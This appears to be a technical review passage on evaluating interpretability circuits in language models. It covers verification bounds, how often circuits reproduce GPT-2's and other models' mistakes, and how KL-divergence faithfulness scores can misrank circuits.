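The highest divergence in a sample may be lower than the true maximum, because a worse prompt may exist outside the sample. A high percentile is easier to bound. To get an upper limit on the 99th percentile, the value that only 1% of prompt pairs exceed, we can draw 1,049 pairs independently and take the sixth-highest divergence. About ten of the draws should lie above the true 99th percentile, and the chance that fewer than six do is about 5%, so the sixth-highest value is an upper limit with 95% confidence. The same method needs about 31,000 pairs to bound the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence.

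Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) tested circuits on every input in a region instead of a sample in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used a verifier, a program that proves statements about a network's outputs. They joined the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input, and the verifier checked whether the two outputs could differ by more than a set tolerance anywhere within a small distance of given images. Their search removed a component only if the verifier could prove that the circuit would stay within the tolerance without it.

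On four image datasets, circuits from an ordinary search, which tested only sampled images, met this condition in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. The certified circuits met it every time and were only slightly larger. On one dataset, the certified search took about 50 minutes on average, compared with a quarter of a second for the ordinary one. The networks were small vision models, and current verifiers can't handle leading language models. The guarantee also covers only the neighbourhoods of the chosen images.

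### Agreement on right and wrong answers

In the worst-matched IOI examples, the circuit made mistakes that the model didn't. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, studied the reverse case, in which the model makes a mistake and the circuit gives the right answer. They split the test prompts into those the model gets right and those it gets wrong, and measured how often the circuit gives the model's answer in each group.

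For IOI, the model's answer is whichever of the two names has the higher logit. GPT-2 small got 884 of 100,000 prompts wrong. The table shows how often four circuits gave the model's answer under mean ablation and under resampling.

| Circuit | Size | Model right, mean | Model wrong, mean | Model right, resampling | Model wrong, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
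| ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

Under mean ablation, all four circuits reproduce nearly all of the model's right answers but fewer than half of its mistakes. Even the EAP-IG circuit, which contains a fifth of the model's edges, misses most of them. All three automated methods used KL divergence from the model, which also penalises a circuit for correcting the model's mistakes, so the gap can't be explained by the searches rewarding correct answers.

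High faithfulness does not mean that a circuit reproduces the model's mistakes. Under mean ablation, the hand-found circuit has a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduces only 15.2% of the model's mistakes. The figures are 0.644 and 40.6% under resampling, and 0.906 and 10.0% under optimal ablation, so the circuit reproduces the most mistakes where its faithfulness is lowest. Part of the reason is that, under resampling, the circuit chooses the wrong name more often overall, including on 8.8% of the prompts the model gets right.

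### How circuit error hides the gap

We can split circuit error into the same two groups:

circuit error = (share right × disagreement there) + (share wrong × disagreement there)

For the hand-found circuit under mean ablation, this gives:

0.9912 × 0.005 + 0.0088 × 0.848 ≈ 0.0050 + 0.0075 ≈ 0.012

The circuit's overall error is about 1.2%, but it misses 85% of the model's mistakes. About 60% of its disagreements with the model occur on fewer than 1% of the prompts.

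A rule that always picks the name that occurs once disagrees with the model on every mistake and nowhere else, so its circuit error is 0.88%. This is lower than the hand-found circuit's error, even though the rule uses no information about GPT-2. The EAP-IG circuit reproduces almost three times as many of the model's mistakes as the hand-found circuit, but its circuit error is slightly higher, at about 1.4%, because it gets a few more of the model's right answers wrong.

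The docstring task is different because the model is wrong on 35% of the prompts. EAP-IG's 500-edge circuit agreed with the model on 65.6% of right answers and 69.4% of mistakes under mean ablation, and on 66.3% of each under resampling. These rates are far above chance, since there are 14 possible answers. Under optimal ablation, the circuit again matched right answers more often than mistakes, reproducing about 90% of the right answers and about 60% of the mistakes.

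Under mean ablation, the hand-found docstring circuit reproduced 77.1% of the model's right answers and 35.8% of its mistakes. Its faithfulness was nearly perfect, at 1.017, compared with 0.651 for the EAP-IG circuit. But over all prompts, the EAP-IG circuit gave the model's answer more often, about 67% of the time compared with about 62%. Under resampling, the gap between the hand-found circuit's reproduction rates for right answers and mistakes shrank from 41 points to 8, mainly because it no longer reproduced many of the right answers, so a small gap can come from a poor circuit.

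### Rare mistakes and narrow margins

Search methods may overlook a model's mistakes because so few of the search prompts produce them. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran EAP-IG on benchmark tasks where the models fail more often. On the harder ARC science questions, Gemma-2 2B got 38% of the search prompts wrong. A circuit with 1% of the model's edges still reproduced only 54.4% of its mistakes, compared with 80.3% of its right answers.

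They also gave the mistakes half the total weight in an ACDC search on IOI. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on the model's mistakes, but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on its right answers. At the usual rate of mistakes on this task, that change would raise circuit error from about 2% to more than 9%. A search that minimizes circuit error would therefore reject the circuit that reproduces more of the mistakes.

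Another possibility is that the model's mistakes are close calls, which any small disturbance could reverse. Zhang and colleagues paired each mistake with a right answer that the model preferred by nearly the same margin. On some tasks, this removed the gap between right answers and mistakes. On the harder science questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges in Llama-3.1 8B agreed with the model on 80.0% of all right answers but 46.7% of the close ones, compared with 54.9% of mistakes. But on IOI, the hand-found circuit still reproduced 94.9% of the close right answers and only 14.8% of the close mistakes.

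This rules out a disturbance that is equally likely to push the answer either way, but not one that the circuit leaves out. Suppose the circuit gives the right name a lead of 2 on every prompt, and the rest of the model adds between −3 and 3 to that lead. The model makes a mistake whenever the rest contributes less than −2. The circuit alone is always right, so it reproduces every close right answer and none of the close mistakes. The remaining question is whether the contribution from the rest of the model follows any pattern.

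### Adding the missing computations

To find out, Zhang and colleagues extended the hand-found IOI circuit. They considered 3,574 possible additions, each a head at a particular token position. They used gradients to pick promising ones, then tested these by running the extended circuit. The search rewarded agreement with the model on its mistakes. It penalised larger circuits and any drop of more than half a percentage point in agreement on right answers.

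The final circuit has 63 additions to the original 26 heads. On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model gets wrong, the circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on the mistakes and fell from 99.34% to 98.93% on the right answers. Random extensions with a similar structure reached 17% to 41% on the mistakes. Simply raising the logit of the giver's name, by an amount that lost as many right answers as the extension did, reached only 20%. The additions therefore supply information about which prompts the model gets wrong, beyond a general push towards the wrong name.

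The overall circuit error hardly reflects this improvement. It falls only from about 1.4% to 1.3%, because the extended circuit reproduces 137 more of the model's mistakes but 106 fewer of its right answers. On a further sample of 5,200 prompts, agreement on right answers fell by 0.85 points, more than the limit set for the search. Under resampling, however, the extended circuit did better than the original on both mistakes and right answers.

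Zhang and colleagues then traced how the added heads produced these 137 mistakes. In "Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model wrongly prefers "Courtney". Information about the object changes what the S-inhibition heads read at the second "Courtney", and the name movers then attend more to the giver. Patching only this changed signal into the original circuit's name movers reproduced 120 of the 137 mistakes. Replacing the object information in the added heads' input with that for "snack" restored the right answer in 107 cases. This fits the earlier finding that the original circuit does worse with some objects than with others, although neither study identifies what about the objects matters.

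Another route begins with five heads in the first layer, which change how the model represents the recipient's name. This alters the keys that the name movers use to find the name, and patching these keys alone reproduced 35 of the mistakes. Wang and colleagues had focused on the queries instead.

### When a better score favours the worse circuit

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same people, then tested whether the usual scores would select the better circuit if a search had already found it. The team compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They call it misranking when the circuit with the better score reproduces the model's answers less well on new prompts. Their main score is KL divergence, which they call faithfulness.

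The experiments used four tasks in pretrained models: IOI, Greater-Than, docstring and acronym completion. Ten more tasks came from InterpBench, a collection of small, partly synthetic transformers with known circuits. The "worse" circuit in a pair is the one that gives the model's answer less often on 100 test prompts under resampling, regardless of which circuit is further from the known one. Each test prompt was run with three different replacement prompts. For Greater-Than, the comparison counted valid endings instead of agreement with the model.

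Geng and colleagues first made the circuits without a search, by replacing some components of a published or known circuit with others. When they also used resampling for the score, KL divergence misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on the pretrained tasks and 0.7% to 16.3% on the InterpBench tasks. They then ran four search methods 30 times on every task and compared circuits from the same method. The table gives the share of pairs that KL divergence misranked.

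| Search method | Pretrained, resampling | Pretrained, zero ablation | InterpBench, resampling | InterpBench, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 44.1% | 7.2% | 29.5% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 37.6% | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 39.9% | 8.4% | 51.9% |
| Learned masks on edges | 13.2% | 42.9% | 16.2% | 38.9% |

Random scores would misrank about half of the pairs, or fewer if some were tied. The higher rates on pretrained models may be partly due to interactions between components, which are rare in models compiled from known algorithms.

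Many of the reversals under resampling are small. On the pretrained tasks, the circuit with the better score was on average 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points worse, or three to six of the 300 test runs. Some of these pairs might rank the other way on another set of test prompts. Among the circuits made by swapping components, fewer than 1% of all pairs had a reversal of five points or more under resampling.

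Zero ablation produced much larger losses. On Greater-Than, KL divergence misranked 53.4% of the pairs made by swapping, and the circuit it ranked as better was 25.5 points worse on average. However, the KL score was computed with zero ablation, while resampling was used to determine which circuit was worse. The result is further evidence that a circuit's score depends on the ablation, but it doesn't show that resampling gives the correct order.

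Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to the altered inputs that a circuit's components receive when the rest of the network is ablated. To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs of circuits and restored some of the outside signals to their values in the intact model, in the same places for both circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking both on the prompts used for the search and on new prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough.

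Geng and colleagues tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair, so a few corrections may be due to chance, although each had to work on both groups of prompts. The restored signals may also have supplied information that the circuit couldn't compute. They acknowledge this, and offer the procedure as a way to diagnose misranking, not as a new score. They also note that their test compares the circuits' behaviour, not their mechanisms.

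### Explaining a capability or every output

Both studies treat it as a fault when a circuit corrects the model's mistakes. One objection is that researchers look for circuits to explain how a model does a task, not to predict all its outputs. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), for example, a set of 189 heads performs the task better than the intact model. With one kind of label, the heads' average margin for the right answer is 0.89, compared with 0.55 for the model. This looks like a success if the goal is to explain the model's ability, but the circuit still doesn't match the model.

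A comment under the forum post *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* defends this narrower aim. Someone may want to know why a model does well on average, to predict whether it will also do well on new data. KL divergence would then penalise an explanation for leaving out random interference between parts of the model, even though that interference has nothing to do with why the model succeeds. Wu and colleagues similarly argue that agreement on a single prompt is weak evidence, because a circuit can compute a very different function that happens to match the model's on that prompt. They would judge a circuit over the whole range of inputs that defines the task.

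These arguments are good reasons not to reject a circuit over one odd prompt, but the IOI results involve hundreds of mistakes. The extension was also selected on one set of prompts and reproduced three-quarters of the mistakes on another, which would be very unlikely if the mistakes were just random interference. But the extension needed 63 additions to recover 137 mistakes in 26,000 prompts, so someone who wants a short account of how GPT-2 usually finds the right name could reasonably leave the additions out.

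That choice is harder to defend when a model fails often. Qwen-2.5 0.5B gets 271 of the 586 harder science questions wrong, nearly half. The choice also makes a circuit less useful for diagnosis, since a circuit that gives the right answer can't show why the model gave a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting how often the circuit agrees with the model separately for the model's right and wrong answers, at several circuit sizes and with the ablation stated. For tasks with more than two answers, they also recommend reporting how often the circuit corrects the model's mistake and how often it makes a different one.
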